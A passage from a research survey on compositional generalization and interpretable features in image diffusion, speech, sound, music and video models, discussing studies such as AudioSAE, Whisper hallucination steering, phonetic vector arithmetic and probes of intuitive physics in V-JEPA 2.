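This is the same calculation as the blue-square prediction. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can go wrong for two reasons. The formula is generally inexact while the picture is noisy, unless the objects affect separate pixels or separate features. The network's scores are also unreliable for pictures unlike those it was trained on.

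They separated the two problems with simple clouds of points, for which they could calculate the exact scores. When the target lay outside the training data, the error was 0.11 with the exact scores and 0.39 with scores learned from 10,000 examples. They then added a correction method that runs many attempts in parallel and keeps the most promising. With 256 attempts, the correction amplified the network's mistakes, raising the error with the learned scores to 2.82, while the error with the exact scores stayed at 0.11.

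Soiffer and colleagues found similar behaviour with pictures of rooms. A couch and a painting usually occupy different parts of a room, and the model could often combine them. A couch and a coffee table can need the same floor space. When rooms with both were common in training, the correction method helped the model draw them. When such rooms were rare, the two never appeared together in the example pictures, which were badly warped. The paper gives no success rates. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method applied after training can fix this for ordinary diffusion models, and suggest that models designed for composition might do better.

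*Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) describes a method that finds peaks in the probabilities a diffusion model has learned and combines them to guide image generation. Its results support the more optimistic view that the learned probabilities already contain unseen combinations, though the tests covered only new combinations of known parts. Because the method works on a model after training, its success is in some tension with the conjecture, though the conjecture covers only certain settings.

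Large text-to-image models also had trouble with unusual requests in spring 2026. In *SEDGE* (2026), several of them drew a peacock touching an ice cream instead of eating it, or added stray wings and birds to a picture of suitcases. A smaller model, with 1.6 billion parameters, used an explicit map of which image concepts depend on which words. It followed the requests more faithfully than a model with 20 billion parameters, and about as well as GPT-5.2.

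### Learned from data or built into the network?

Researchers disagree about whether such abilities emerge from ordinary training or need a network designed for them. For generators, they disagree partly about where locality comes from. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) attributes novelty to the architecture. It derives what a diffusion model for discrete data will produce if its design makes it local and makes it treat every position alike. But this explanation is incomplete for the common type of model that fills in masked pieces.

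Lukoianov and colleagues disagree, arguing that networks become local because neighbouring pixels in photographs are correlated. *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) cites their evidence that networks of different designs learn similarly local scores. *Sparsely Supervised Diffusion* (2026) builds on their analysis and argues that hiding parts of the training signal changes the correlations a model learns, and therefore how local the model is.

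Neither explanation alone fits Bradley's results. The three ordinary models had the same architecture and pictures and differed only in the form of the request, yet one reached seven objects while the others stopped at two and three. The table also suggests that built-in locality matters most when training data are poor. When each training picture had one object, only the model with built-in locality could draw more than one, but when pictures had up to five, an ordinary model with fully marked requests did just as well.

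One could test whether locality comes from the data or from the network's design by applying the same random shuffle to the pixels of every training image. The correlations would remain, but correlated pixels would no longer be neighbours. If the data are enough to produce locality, a transformer with no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels should learn which scattered pixels belong together and recombine objects as well as before. A convolutional network should do much worse, because it is built for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. The test would require networks carefully matched for size and training. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) avoids comparing architectures because a controlled comparison is delicate.

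The most informative measurement for recombination in general would be the share of possible combinations a model must be trained on. The small transformers that learned binding needed about 30% of all possible objects, and with 125,000 possible objects the jump in accuracy still came between 30% and 40%. No collection of photographs could contain 30% of all combinations of ordinary concepts. If the threshold stays that high for real pictures, training alone won't produce binding, and models will need designs that build in the structure. Large collections may be enough, however, if the threshold falls as the number of concepts grows.

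Researchers could find out with the experiment already suggested for large encoders, which removes chosen pairs of concepts from the training photographs. They would vary the share of pairs removed, and test generators and networks with built-in structure as well as encoders. Some pairs should occupy separate parts of a picture, like the couch and the painting, and others should affect the same pixels, like a shape and its colour. Pairs that affect the same pixels matter more, because encoders and generators already do fairly well on pairs that occupy separate parts.

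## Evidence from speech, sound and music

In pictures, the properties hardest to recombine are those that affect the same pixels. In sound, such overlap is normal. When a dog barks over traffic, both sounds contribute to every sample of the recording, and a single voice conveys the speaker, the vowel and the pitch in the same few milliseconds. However, sound waves add together, whereas objects in a picture hide one another. A recording of several sounds is therefore their exact sum, unlike a photograph of several objects, though an encoder may not preserve this additive structure.

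Sound features also take longer to inspect, because a person can glance at nine photographs in seconds but has to listen to clips one at a time. Singh, Cherep and Maes (2025), in *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models*, estimate that listening to ten clips for each of 655 features would take about 18 hours.

### Sparse features in two speech encoders

The most detailed study of readable features in speech encoders is *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, February 2026), which trained an SAE on every encoder layer of two networks, OpenAI's Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper learned from 680,000 hours of speech in many languages, mainly by transcribing it. HuBERT learned from English speech without transcripts by filling in hidden stretches of audio. Each SAE had 6,144 features, of which about 50 were active in each 20-millisecond frame.

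Some of the features match things a listener can name, such as laughter, sighs and whispering. A pair in HuBERT's eleventh layer mark where speech begins and ends. No single feature reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

The researchers also labelled a feature with a phoneme (a speech sound such as "b" or "ee") if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's, at least one active feature had the right label. This is a lenient test, because a frame can have dozens of active features and only one has to match. Comparing these scores with scores for shuffled labels would help show how many of the matches are due to chance.

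Automatic descriptions were less precise. A captioning model described the clips that activated each feature, and a language model summarised the captions. One feature that responded to the sound "ba" was described as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had been trained mostly on music and sound effects. *AR&D* (2026), a method for naming concepts in audio language models, also summarises captions, so it could lose the same kind of detail.

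Aparin and colleagues report that over 50% of features were stable when they retrained an SAE from a different random start, but this figure applies only to HuBERT's later layers. They counted a feature as stable if some feature in the other SAE was active on mostly the same frames. On speech, the share of stable features was 7% in the first layer, 48% in the seventh, 70% in the tenth and 51% in the last. The share was lower on music (55% in the tenth layer and 37% in the last) and on sound effects (44% in the tenth and 30% in the last).

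Only 180 of HuBERT's 6,144 final-layer features, about 3%, had a match in Whisper. Aparin and colleagues think this is because the two encoders learned from different data and for different purposes. The dictionary fitted jointly to three image encoders had far more shared features, but that method favours shared features.

### Easy to find, hard to erase

Aparin and colleagues tested whether HuBERT's features separate one concept from another, using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet. They deleted features in order of how much each revealed about the vowel "A", and retrained a classifier after each deletion. Removing 1,152 features, or 19%, almost completely erased "A". The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% of the features were gone. Based on these results, the paper states that erasing a concept takes 19–27% of the features.

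That range depends heavily on the classifier. A version with a standard penalty on large weights could no longer identify the vowel after only 160 to 400 deletions, or 3–6% of the features. Aparin and colleagues prefer the version without the penalty because it can use any trace of the vowel that remains. But that version had more features than training examples and didn't converge well, so neither figure is very reliable.

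A vowel is much easier to recognise than to erase. One or two features were enough to recognise it, but hundreds of others also contained information about it. Accents were similar, and erasing them required removing around 2,000 features. In work on text that the paper cites, removing a few dozen features was enough to erase a concept. If each concept had its own direction and few others overlapped with it, erasing a vowel should be much easier.

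The study also covers a narrow range of encoders. Its detailed analysis uses small versions of HuBERT and Whisper, which date from 2021 and 2022. The team also tried EnCodec, a codec (a network that compresses audio so that another network can rebuild it), but left it out because its SAE used only about as many features as the embedding had dimensions, which wasn't sparse enough to be useful.

*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, Zang and colleagues, 2025) did analyse EnCodec, but its results largely agree. Depending on the settings, between 55% and 95% of EnCodec's features were inactive at a time, compared with more than 99% for another codec, WavTokenizer. Even at 95%, a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 800 active at once. Linear probes on all the features together still recovered much about the sound. They chose the correct pitch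 bin out of 66 in 75–87% of cases across the codecs tested, and the correct loudness bin out of 20 in 56–63% of cases on EnCodec. So a codec's embeddings can be easy to decode even if they don't break down into a few nameable parts.

*Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes scoring a codec by how much worse a classifier recognises accents from SAE features than from the original embedding. The score measures how much accent information the SAE keeps, but people might still be unable to tell what any feature represents.

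### Steering Whisper away from imaginary speech

Whisper sometimes produces fluent text for recordings that contain no speech, such as traffic noise. *AudioSAE* tested whether changing Whisper's SAE features could prevent this. The researchers trained a classifier to predict these errors from the features, picked the 100 features with the largest weights, and shifted each in the direction that made an error less likely. Across three sets of recordings without speech, the share that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to 11%. On real speech, the share of words it got wrong rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the strength of the edit brought false detections close to zero, but Whisper then got 98% of the words in real speech wrong.

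*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, June 2026) is a follow-up that used a larger model and a stricter method. It chose all settings on one group of recordings and measured the results on another. It compared SAE features with a simpler edit that adds one direction, the average difference between the activations for recordings that do and don't cause errors. The table shows how often Whisper accepted non-speech as speech, its word error rate on an English test set, and its character error rate on a Chinese one.

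| Whisper version and edit | Non-speech accepted | English errors | Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no edit | 72.6% | 3.5% | 27.0% |
| Small, one direction, last layer | 65.6% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| Small, 25 SAE features, last layer | 14.1% | 4.5% | 93.0% |
| Large, no edit | 86.9% | 2.1% | 10.5% |
| Large, one direction, last layer | 82.4% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Large, 10 SAE features, last layer | 29.0% | 2.4% | 39.3% |
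| Large, 10 SAE features, two layers | 27.3% | 3.7% | 66.2% |

The SAE edits worked much better than the single direction, although adding that direction at three layers of the small model lowered that model's rate to 40.6%. On one of the test sets, editing two layers of the large model worked almost as well as retraining part of the network. The edited model accepted 19.9% of non-speech, compared with 15.5% for the retrained one.

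The damage to Chinese is severe, but steering causes only part of it. The SAEs had not been trained on Chinese speech, and passing the large model's activations through an SAE without changing any features doubled the model's errors on the Chinese test set, on average across layers. The method replaces Whisper's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, so anything the SAE's features don't capture is lost. Saving the reconstruction error and adding it back, as some image researchers do, might prevent much of this damage.

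A low rate of false detections can also mean the edit has broken the model. Editing the first layer of small Whisper reduced the rate to 0.9%, but the English error rate rose to 124% (it can exceed 100% because the model also inserts extra words).

Both studies show that changing a few features can change what Whisper does. But a classifier chose the features, and the edits worked without anyone knowing what each feature represents. The studies are therefore better evidence that the features are useful for control than that they are readable. Making the same edit to randomly chosen features would show how much the choice matters.

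### Describing neurons in sound classifiers

*AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) adapts network dissection, which matches individual neurons in image networks to labelled concepts, for use on audio networks. It uses a captioning model to describe about 2,000 everyday sounds, such as rain and church bells. For each neuron, a language model then summarises what the most activating clips have in common. Finally, the method removes anything that also appears in the summary of the least activating clips.

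Each neuron in a classifier's last layer corresponds to a known class, so the descriptions can be checked. The method named all 50 neurons correctly for AST, a transformer trained on labelled sounds. For BEATs, which was pretrained without labels, it named 58% correctly when only the last layer was then trained on labels, and 76% when the whole network was.

For the middle layers, there are no known correct descriptions to compare against. Wu and colleagues first asked online workers to describe the clips but found the results unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to describe what a group of sounds has in common. They then rated 120 descriptions themselves, giving an average of 3.49 out of 5. This is weak evidence, since they were judging their own method.

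Removing neurons gave better evidence. Switching off the AST neurons whose descriptions mentioned a class lowered the network's score for that class by 10.7, compared with 6.8 for other classes. Switching off a similar number of random neurons lowered both by about 13.5. The neurons with matching descriptions therefore mattered more for the named sound than for other sounds, although removing them also lowered the other scores substantially. In BEATs with only its last layer trained on labels, the difference almost disappeared, with drops of 0.65 for the named class and 0.55 for the others.

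Labels also affected how focused the neurons were. Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as uninterpretable if the captions of its top clips had too little in common. In AST, such neurons became rarer in deeper layers, while in the version of BEATs trained without labels they were equally common in all layers. This supports the suspicion that the very readable neurons in image classifiers partly result from training on labels. But the test relies on captions, so it might wrongly count a neuron as uninterpretable if the neuron tracked a particular frequency across many kinds of sound.

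### Concepts in music models

Singh and colleagues trained SAEs on MusicGen, a network that generates music. Each MusicGen token covers about 20 milliseconds, too short to interpret by ear, so they averaged each feature's activation over whole clips of about ten seconds. They kept features that were active in 1–25% of the clips, which left 4,697 across all the SAEs. Some matched familiar categories, such as taiko drums, baroque harpsichord and rock guitar solos. Others, such as a single instrument holding a single note, were recognisable but had no standard name.

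They also tested whether the features affect the music. They gave MusicGen the prompt "Simple melody", pushed one feature to its maximum strength, and measured whether the output became more similar to the clips that activate the feature. It did for 268 of the 1,071 features, or 25%. Random changes should have increased the similarity for about half the features, so pushing a feature this hard probably often damaged the music.

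Steering was convincing in the best cases, though. Ten listeners heard an example of the target sound and chose which of three outputs matched it best. They chose the steered output 66 times out of 100, the unedited output 17 times, and an output steered in a random direction 17 times. The test used features from the 50 that had responded best to steering, so it shows that some features can steer the sound but not how many.

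Musical concepts also come in ordered families, which a list of separate features doesn't show. Raising a C major chord by a semitone gives C♯ major, and twelve such steps lead back to C. Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, looked for this structure in two music encoders, MuQ and MusicFM:

1. Make copies of each recording at three pitches, one semitone apart.
2. Train one SAE for each pitch, and require all three to use the same numbered features at the same moment. Feature 40 in the second SAE should then represent whatever feature 40 in the first represents, but a semitone higher.
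3. Find the feature in the original SAE whose direction best matches that higher version. This is feature 40's successor.
4. Follow the successors from feature to feature and see whether the chain returns to its start.

Several chains closed into rings after twelve steps, including one for major chords and one for minor chords. Naming one feature in a ring is enough to name the other eleven. Another ring followed the key of the music in an unexpected way. In a piece in B♭ major, its E♭ feature was active when the chord was built on E♭, the fourth note of the scale, and other chords did not activate the ring.

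The training encourages features to line up across pitches but doesn't require any chain to return to its starting point after exactly twelve steps, so the rings probably aren't just a product of the method. They resemble the circle of hues, which an SAE divides among separate features.

### Adding and subtracting speech sounds

Speech is an unusually good test of composition because phoneticians already describe each sound as a combination of properties. A speaker makes both [b] and [p] by closing the lips, but the vocal folds vibrate for [b], which makes it "voiced". [d] and [t] differ in the same way, but are made with the tongue behind the teeth. If an encoder represents voicing as a direction, [d] − [t] should isolate it, and adding the result to [p] should give something close to [b].

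Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested this in 96 languages with three encoders that had learned only from English speech. They used a standard table of phonetic properties to find sets of four sounds related in this way, then scored each set as follows:

1. Take random recordings of the four sounds, and average the encoder's output over the duration of each sound.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between [b] and [p] + [d] − [t], and average it over many recordings.
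3. Compute the similarity between two different recordings of [b], which serves as a ceiling, and between [b] and a random other sound, which serves as a floor.
4. Count a success if the result is clearly above the floor and clearly below the ceiling.

The table shows the share of successes. It also includes two standard summaries of the sound spectrum that involve no learning, the mel spectrogram and MFCCs.

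| Representation | English (236 sets) | 95 other languages (468 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 92% | 93% |
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCCs, from the whole recording | 19% | 19% |
| MFCCs, from the isolated sound | 67% | 50% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% | 0% |

WavLM's result is impressive, since 68% of the sets from other languages include a sound that English lacks. The results for the other two encoders are less convincing, because MFCCs from isolated sounds did better than either of them outside English. This means part of the structure is already in the acoustics.

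The floor, which is the similarity of a random sound to [b], is also low. The sounds [p] and [d] each share most of their properties with [b], so almost any sensible combination of them will resemble [b] more than a random sound does. Suppose sounds that differ in one property have a similarity of 0.4, sounds that differ in both have 0.2, and a random sound has 0.1. Then [p] + [d] − [t] has a similarity of 0.45 to [b], well above the floor. But [p] alone already scores 0.4, and the distance from the predicted point to [b] is greater than the length of [b]'s vector. A better floor would be the similarity of [p] or [d] alone. Choi and colleagues also ran a stricter test on fewer sets, which checked whether the step from [p] to [b] is parallel to the step from [t] to [d]. The learned encoders again beat the spectral summaries.

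### Degrees of voicing

The second experiment is stronger because it changes the sound. Choi and colleagues trained a vocoder, a network that turns WavLM's embeddings back into audio. They computed a voicing vector v by subtracting the average embedding of voiceless consonants from that of voiced ones. Then they replaced a consonant's embedding r with r + λv, for λ between −5 and 5, and measured the resulting audio.

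Voicing after a [b] began earlier with a positive λ and later with a negative one. At high positive values, it began before the lips would have opened. Voicing therefore changed gradually instead of switching on or off. The researchers repeated this for eight properties, including nasality and tongue height, and the acoustic measurements always moved in the direction that phonetics predicts.

An experiment by Choi and colleagues comes close to a true test of recombination. WavLM was trained only on English, which has front vowels and rounded vowels but no front rounded vowel like the one in the French "tu", so its training data probably contained very few examples of the combination. When Choi and colleagues added the rounding vector to the vowel [i], as in "see", the resonances of the voice dropped as they do when a speaker rounds the lips.

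However, these directions don't match the simplest version of the theory. A voicing vector from a single pair of sounds, such as [b] and [p], had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector averaged over many consonants. The equation in the paper's title is therefore a rough approximation, and a reliable vector needs many examples. The theory of additive composition also requires vectors for different properties to be at right angles, but those for nasality and voicing point partly the same way, which makes sense because nasal sounds are nearly always voiced. The audio depends on the vocoder as well as on WavLM, and the study used only one vocoder design.

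### Two tests for mixtures of sounds

A speech sound combines several properties, and a sound scene combines several sources. *Evaluating Compositional Structure in Audio Representations* (Chen, Steers and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a test for each kind of composition. Its scenes are ten-second clips with one to four synthetic sources, each with a timbre, pitch, repetition rate and loudness. Each of these properties has eight possible values.

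The first test, A-COAT, asks whether adding the same sounds to two different scenes changes their embeddings in the same way. Let A and C be two scenes, and let B and D be the same scenes after adding the sources T. If z is the embedding of a scene, the score is

cos(z_B − z_A, z_D − z_C)

A score of 1 means that both changes point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

The second test, A-TRE, measures how well the embedding can be predicted from a list of the sources' properties. It learns one vector for each property value and adds up the four vectors for each source. A small transformer then combines these sums into a predicted embedding. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted and real embeddings.

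| Encoder | Training | A-COAT | A-TRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioMAE | Fill in hidden patches | 0.41 | 0.99 |
| BEATs | Predict hidden tokens | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| CLAP | Match sounds with captions | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Whisper | Transcribe speech | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| PANNs | Label sounds | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| PaSST | Label sounds | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Plain downsampling | None | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Random numbers | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

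Downsampling, which reduces the recording to 768 numbers by sampling the waveform less often, gets a perfect A-COAT score although it learns nothing. Because waveforms add, the downsampled mix of A and T equals the downsampled A plus the downsampled T. Subtracting the downsampled A leaves the downsampled T, and so does subtracting the downsampled C from the downsampled mix of C and T. Any linear operation on the waveform would get the same score, so additivity alone is weak evidence that an encoder represents the sources in a useful form.

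A good encoder may need to give up some additivity. A quiet flute is obvious in a silent room and inaudible beside a drill, so an encoder that represents what a listener would notice should respond differently to it in the two cases. *Semantic Sound Separation with Latent Mixture Invariant Training* (2026) adapts a sound separation method that relies on waveforms adding up, and has to change the procedure because, "unlike waveforms, embeddings are not additive".

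The random baseline is also too easy to beat because it does not use the recording. Even an untrained network would preserve some of the waveform's additive structure, so without a score for an untrained copy of AudioMAE, it is unclear how much of the 0.41 comes from training.

The A-TRE scores look much higher, but cosine similarity can be misleading. If all the embeddings share a large component, even a prediction that ignores the scene will score well. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second components, the only ones that differ, are opposite. A score of 0.99 would be more informative if it were compared with the score from always predicting the average embedding, or computed after subtracting that average from every vector.

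### Predicting combinations that were left out

In *Do Audio Representations Compose Additively?* (September 2026), Xue, Guo and colleagues used controls that deal with much of this problem. They used real recordings to test whether the embedding of an unseen combination of sounds can be predicted from other combinations. They grouped clips with exactly the same labels and averaged each group's embeddings. Then they hid about a fifth of the groups and fitted one vector per label to the rest, so that the vectors for "dog" and "traffic" should add up to the average embedding of clips with both. They used those vectors to predict the hidden groups' averages.

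One control shuffled the labels before fitting. The other, label overlap, did not assume that embeddings are additive. It either copied the embedding of the training group with the most similar labels or averaged the embeddings of the training groups, giving more weight to those with similar labels. This control is demanding because a clip of a dog, traffic and rain will probably resemble one of a dog and traffic whether or not the embeddings are additive.

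The table shows results for FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds labelled with 200 categories. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among the predicted embeddings with the pattern among the real ones, after subtracting each set's mean. A score of 1 means the patterns match.

| Encoder | Measure | Sum of label vectors | Shuffled labels | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | CKA | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
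| CLAP | Right group among the five nearest | 57% | 4% | 52% |
| HuBERT | CKA | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| HuBERT | Right group among the five nearest | 8% | 4% | 14% |
| Wav2Vec2 | CKA | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Wav2Vec2 | Right group among the five nearest | 7% | 4% | 11% |

CLAP beat both controls on all five of the study's measures, though its lead over label overlap was modest. The speech encoders did worse than label overlap. In a related test that hid one group at a time, HuBERT's predictions had a cosine similarity of 0.968 with the real embeddings, only slightly above the 0.957 reached with shuffled labels. Nearly all of HuBERT's embeddings point in the same general direction, so almost any prediction would score well.

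Two details limit what can be concluded from this result. The FSD50K labels form a hierarchy, so a clip labelled "bird" also has the labels "wild animal" and "animal". Some of the "combinations" are therefore one sound described at several levels, and predicting them doesn't require combining separate sources. The FSD50K calculation also has no constant term for what all embeddings share, so it may give a clip with three labels too much of the shared part and a clip with one label too little. This particularly disadvantages HuBERT.

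The study's other dataset, CHiME-Home, avoids both problems. It has only seven kinds of household sound, and the calculation subtracts the average embedding first. CLAP's CKA was 0.76, against 0.73 for shuffled labels and 0.62 for label overlap. The shuffled figure is the best of many attempts, so even a small lead over it is some evidence, though it rests on only 66 groups. HuBERT scored 0.48, below its shuffled control of 0.59, so the missing constant doesn't explain its failure.

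### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Chen and colleagues conclude that encoders trained by filling in missing audio compose best, while Xue and colleagues find that two such encoders, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, barely compose. But CLAP is the only encoder that both studies tested, and it did fairly well in both. AudioMAE and BEATs, which composed best in the first study, had learned from all kinds of sound, while HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 had learned only from speech, and the versions in the second study had also been fine-tuned to transcribe it. Their training did little to make them represent the sound of a dog or a passing car separately.

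The phonetic results support this explanation. HuBERT passed 94% of the arithmetic tests on English speech sounds, so its embeddings can combine by addition when it has learned to distinguish the parts. It scored less than half as high in other languages. The data an encoder learned from may therefore matter more than whether its training used labels, captions or hidden audio.

The studies also measure different things. A-TRE covers the pitch and loudness of synthetic tones, while the FSD50K labels are for kinds of sound. An encoder could represent one well and the other badly. Running AudioMAE, BEATs and untrained copies of both through the second study's test would show how much of the disagreement remains.

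### Directions, but not very sparse ones

The audio evidence fits the view that concepts are directions better than it fits the other three views. Averaging the differences between speech sounds gives directions that work across many languages, and moving along them changes the audio smoothly and predictably. The case for single neurons is weaker because it comes mainly from a classifier trained on labels and from descriptions that the researchers rated themselves.

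The evidence doesn't support the strict version, which requires directions to be nearly orthogonal and rarely active. The phonetic directions overlap, hundreds of features carry information about one vowel, and retraining an SAE replaces many of its features. Researchers could train SAEs on WavLM and check whether any feature matches the known voicing vector. If the vector were spread over dozens of features, the SAE would be a poor way to find the direction, even though the direction would be real.

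The other two views also have some support. The rings of chords suggest that some musical concepts lie on a closed curve, though nobody has shown that the encoders use the curve. A good test would be to move an embedding gradually around the ring, then along a straight line between two distant chords, and listen to both through a vocoder. If the curve matters, the straight line should sound wrong. The differences between HuBERT and CLAP show that training also affects which parts appear. But WavLM learned its phonetic directions without labels for any phonetic property, which is evidence against the claim that readable parts appear only where someone has deliberately put them.

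## Evidence from video

Video adds concepts that no single frame contains, such as the speed and direction of motion, whether an object still exists behind a screen, and whether one event caused another. Encoders such as V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 learn from video without labels for any of these concepts. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden patches, and VideoMAE V2 learns by predicting their pixels.

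### Where physical plausibility becomes readable

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, fitted linear probes at every layer of VideoMAE V2 and of three sizes of V-JEPA 2. Their first test used IntPhys, a set of matched pairs of computer-generated clips. One clip in each pair obeys ordinary physics, while in the other an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path. The two clips differ only at the moment of the violation, so a probe cannot tell them apart by the general look of the scene.

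Each probe classified clips as possible or impossible from the average of all the patch embeddings in a layer. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy in the early layers was close to the 50% expected from guessing, then jumped to 85–95% about a third of the way through the network. The largest VideoMAE V2 showed a similar jump, but smaller versions did not reliably do so. Joseph and colleagues call the layers where accuracy jumps the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and declined towards the output, so probing only the final embeddings would underestimate what the encoder represents.

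Probes for detecting shuffled frames also improved at this point, but probes for tasks that depend less on following events in order did not. Those tasks were counting objects, naming objects in photographs and classifying everyday actions. The jump is therefore not a general effect of depth.

### Speed is readable before direction

To find out which physical quantities the network represents, the researchers rendered 392 clips of a single ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but could read direction reliably only from the emergence zone onwards. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, so the network doesn't seem to calculate velocity first and derive acceleration from it, as a physics simulator might.

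The representation of direction also becomes less dependent on location. In the early layers, information about direction is spread across patches, and no single patch has enough to identify it. Between layers 7 and 8 of the 24-layer model, individual patches start to contain enough. A probe fitted to patches in one half of the picture also starts to work on the other half. This is a small success for recombination, since the probe reads familiar directions in places it wasn't fitted to.

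Motion was much harder to read from scenes with several objects. On CLEVRER videos, where simple solids slide and collide, probes for the velocity of individual objects improved at about the same depth, but their R² stayed below about 0.4, whereas R² reached 0.97 for the direction of the lone ball. Averaging over patches may partly explain the gap, because it mixes the motions of different objects.

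### A ring of neurons

Joseph and colleagues then examined the neurons inside the layers. For each one, they fitted the formula

activation = a + b cos θ + c sin θ

where θ is the direction of motion. The fitted curve peaks at one angle, the neuron's preferred direction. At the end of the emergence zone, most neurons responded strongly to direction, and their preferences covered the full circle. Neuroscientists call an arrangement like this a population code, and the motion-sensitive areas of the primate brain have one too.

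A population code is hard to edit one neuron at a time. Suppose three neurons prefer motion at 0°, 120° and 240°, and each responds with the cosine of the angle between its preference and the actual motion. Motion at 0° gives (1, −0.5, −0.5), and motion at 120° gives (−0.5, 1, −0.5). If a researcher changes only the first neuron to its value for 120°, the result is (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5). This pattern doesn't correspond to any direction, so the edit erases the motion instead of turning it to 120°.

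Two numbers would be enough to steer direction in this example, because the three neurons still describe a circle in a plane. In V-JEPA 2, editing only the plane of the circle had little effect, so the researchers measured how many dimensions contain information about direction. They fitted a probe, removed the dimensions it used from the embeddings, fitted another to what was left, and continued until the probes failed. Encoding direction took roughly 40–50 independent features in the emergence zone and up to 80 near the output. Judging plausibility took about 20.

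These counts are probably too high. If a concept lies along a single direction u and a noisy probe finds a direction whose cosine similarity with u is 0.6, removing the probe's direction leaves 64% of the concept's variance for the next probe to find, so one dimension can be counted as several. The count also depends on the stopping rule. Another analysis in the same study, which continued until the probes were weaker, gave 136 dimensions for layer 8.

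The steering results make the broader claim more believable. The layer-8 embeddings of clips with all eight directions were edited so that every clip should appear to move at 90°. A separate probe, fitted to clips not used to design the edit, then measured the direction. Its average error from the target was 82.9° before editing, more than 50° after edits based on one to five probes, and 11.9° after an edit based on 20 probes. So direction is stored redundantly, and an edit has to change many of the copies to work.

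However, this experiment measures the edit's effect on a probe, which may differ from its effect on the network. A better test would pass the edited embeddings through the remaining layers to the predictor that V-JEPA 2 was trained with, and check whether it predicts the ball further along the new path.

### Does the network use direction to judge plausibility?

A physics simulator would use one record of an object's motion for many purposes, including checking whether an event is possible. Joseph and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse in the network by comparing the dimensions used by their direction probes with those used by their plausibility probes. The overlap was 7–13%, about what two random sets of dimensions of the same sizes would have. They conclude that the network has separate representations for different tasks and doesn't reuse its representation of direction.

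This conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. A ball that suddenly reverses is impossible whether it was moving left or right, so neither direction alone is evidence of a violation. A network could check plausibility by comparing directions before and after an event and still store the answer in dimensions unrelated to direction. The overlap would then be low even though the network had used direction at every step.

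An intervention on attention gives more direct evidence. In the emergence zone, some attention heads concentrate on patches nearby in space and time (one time step covers two frames). The team blocked attention to nearby patches in these layers and measured the effect on three probes.

| Attention blocked within | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | Naming objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
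| 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Object naming hardly changed, so local attention matters mostly for motion and physics. Joseph and colleagues interpret it as a mechanism that direction and plausibility share. But the blocks in the last two rows affected the two abilities differently. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility almost to chance while direction remained fairly readable, and the combined block destroyed most of the information about direction while plausibility stayed above chance. These results are better evidence than the overlap figures for their claim that plausibility doesn't depend on a readable direction.

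### When only a stronger probe succeeds

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders trained in different ways, using three kinds of probe. The linear probe and a small neural network (MLP) both received the average of all patch embeddings. The attention probe received the embeddings separately and could compare one moment with another.

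The tests are stricter than classifying single clips. IntPhys2 shows each scene in two physically possible and two impossible versions, and a model gets the scene right only if it rates both possible clips as more plausible than both impossible ones. Random scoring would achieve this 17% of the time. Minimal Video Pairs (MVP) uses pairs of similar clips with opposite answers, and a model must answer correctly for both. Guessing independently on each clip would achieve this 25% of the time.

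| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attention | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48% | 65% | 48% | 88% | 95% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 39% | 66% | 48% | 86% | 94% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 37% | 59% | 43% | 72% | 93% |
| VideoMAE | 31% | 74% | 36% | 65% | 92% |
| VideoMAE V2 | 51% | 59% | 36% | 66% | 90% |
| LTX-Video (a generator) | 50% | 48% | 50% | 69% | 83% |

A simple example may explain the large gap between probes on MVP. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and the event is possible only if the ball's colour hasn't changed. Let red be +1 and blue −1, and let the average embedding contain the mean of the colours before and after. Possible events give +1 or −1, and impossible ones give 0. A linear probe fails because no single threshold separates 0 from both +1 and −1. An MLP can detect whether the mean is far from 0, and an attention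 probe can compare the colours at the two moments. In both cases the encoder represents the colours, but the probe computes whether the event is possible.

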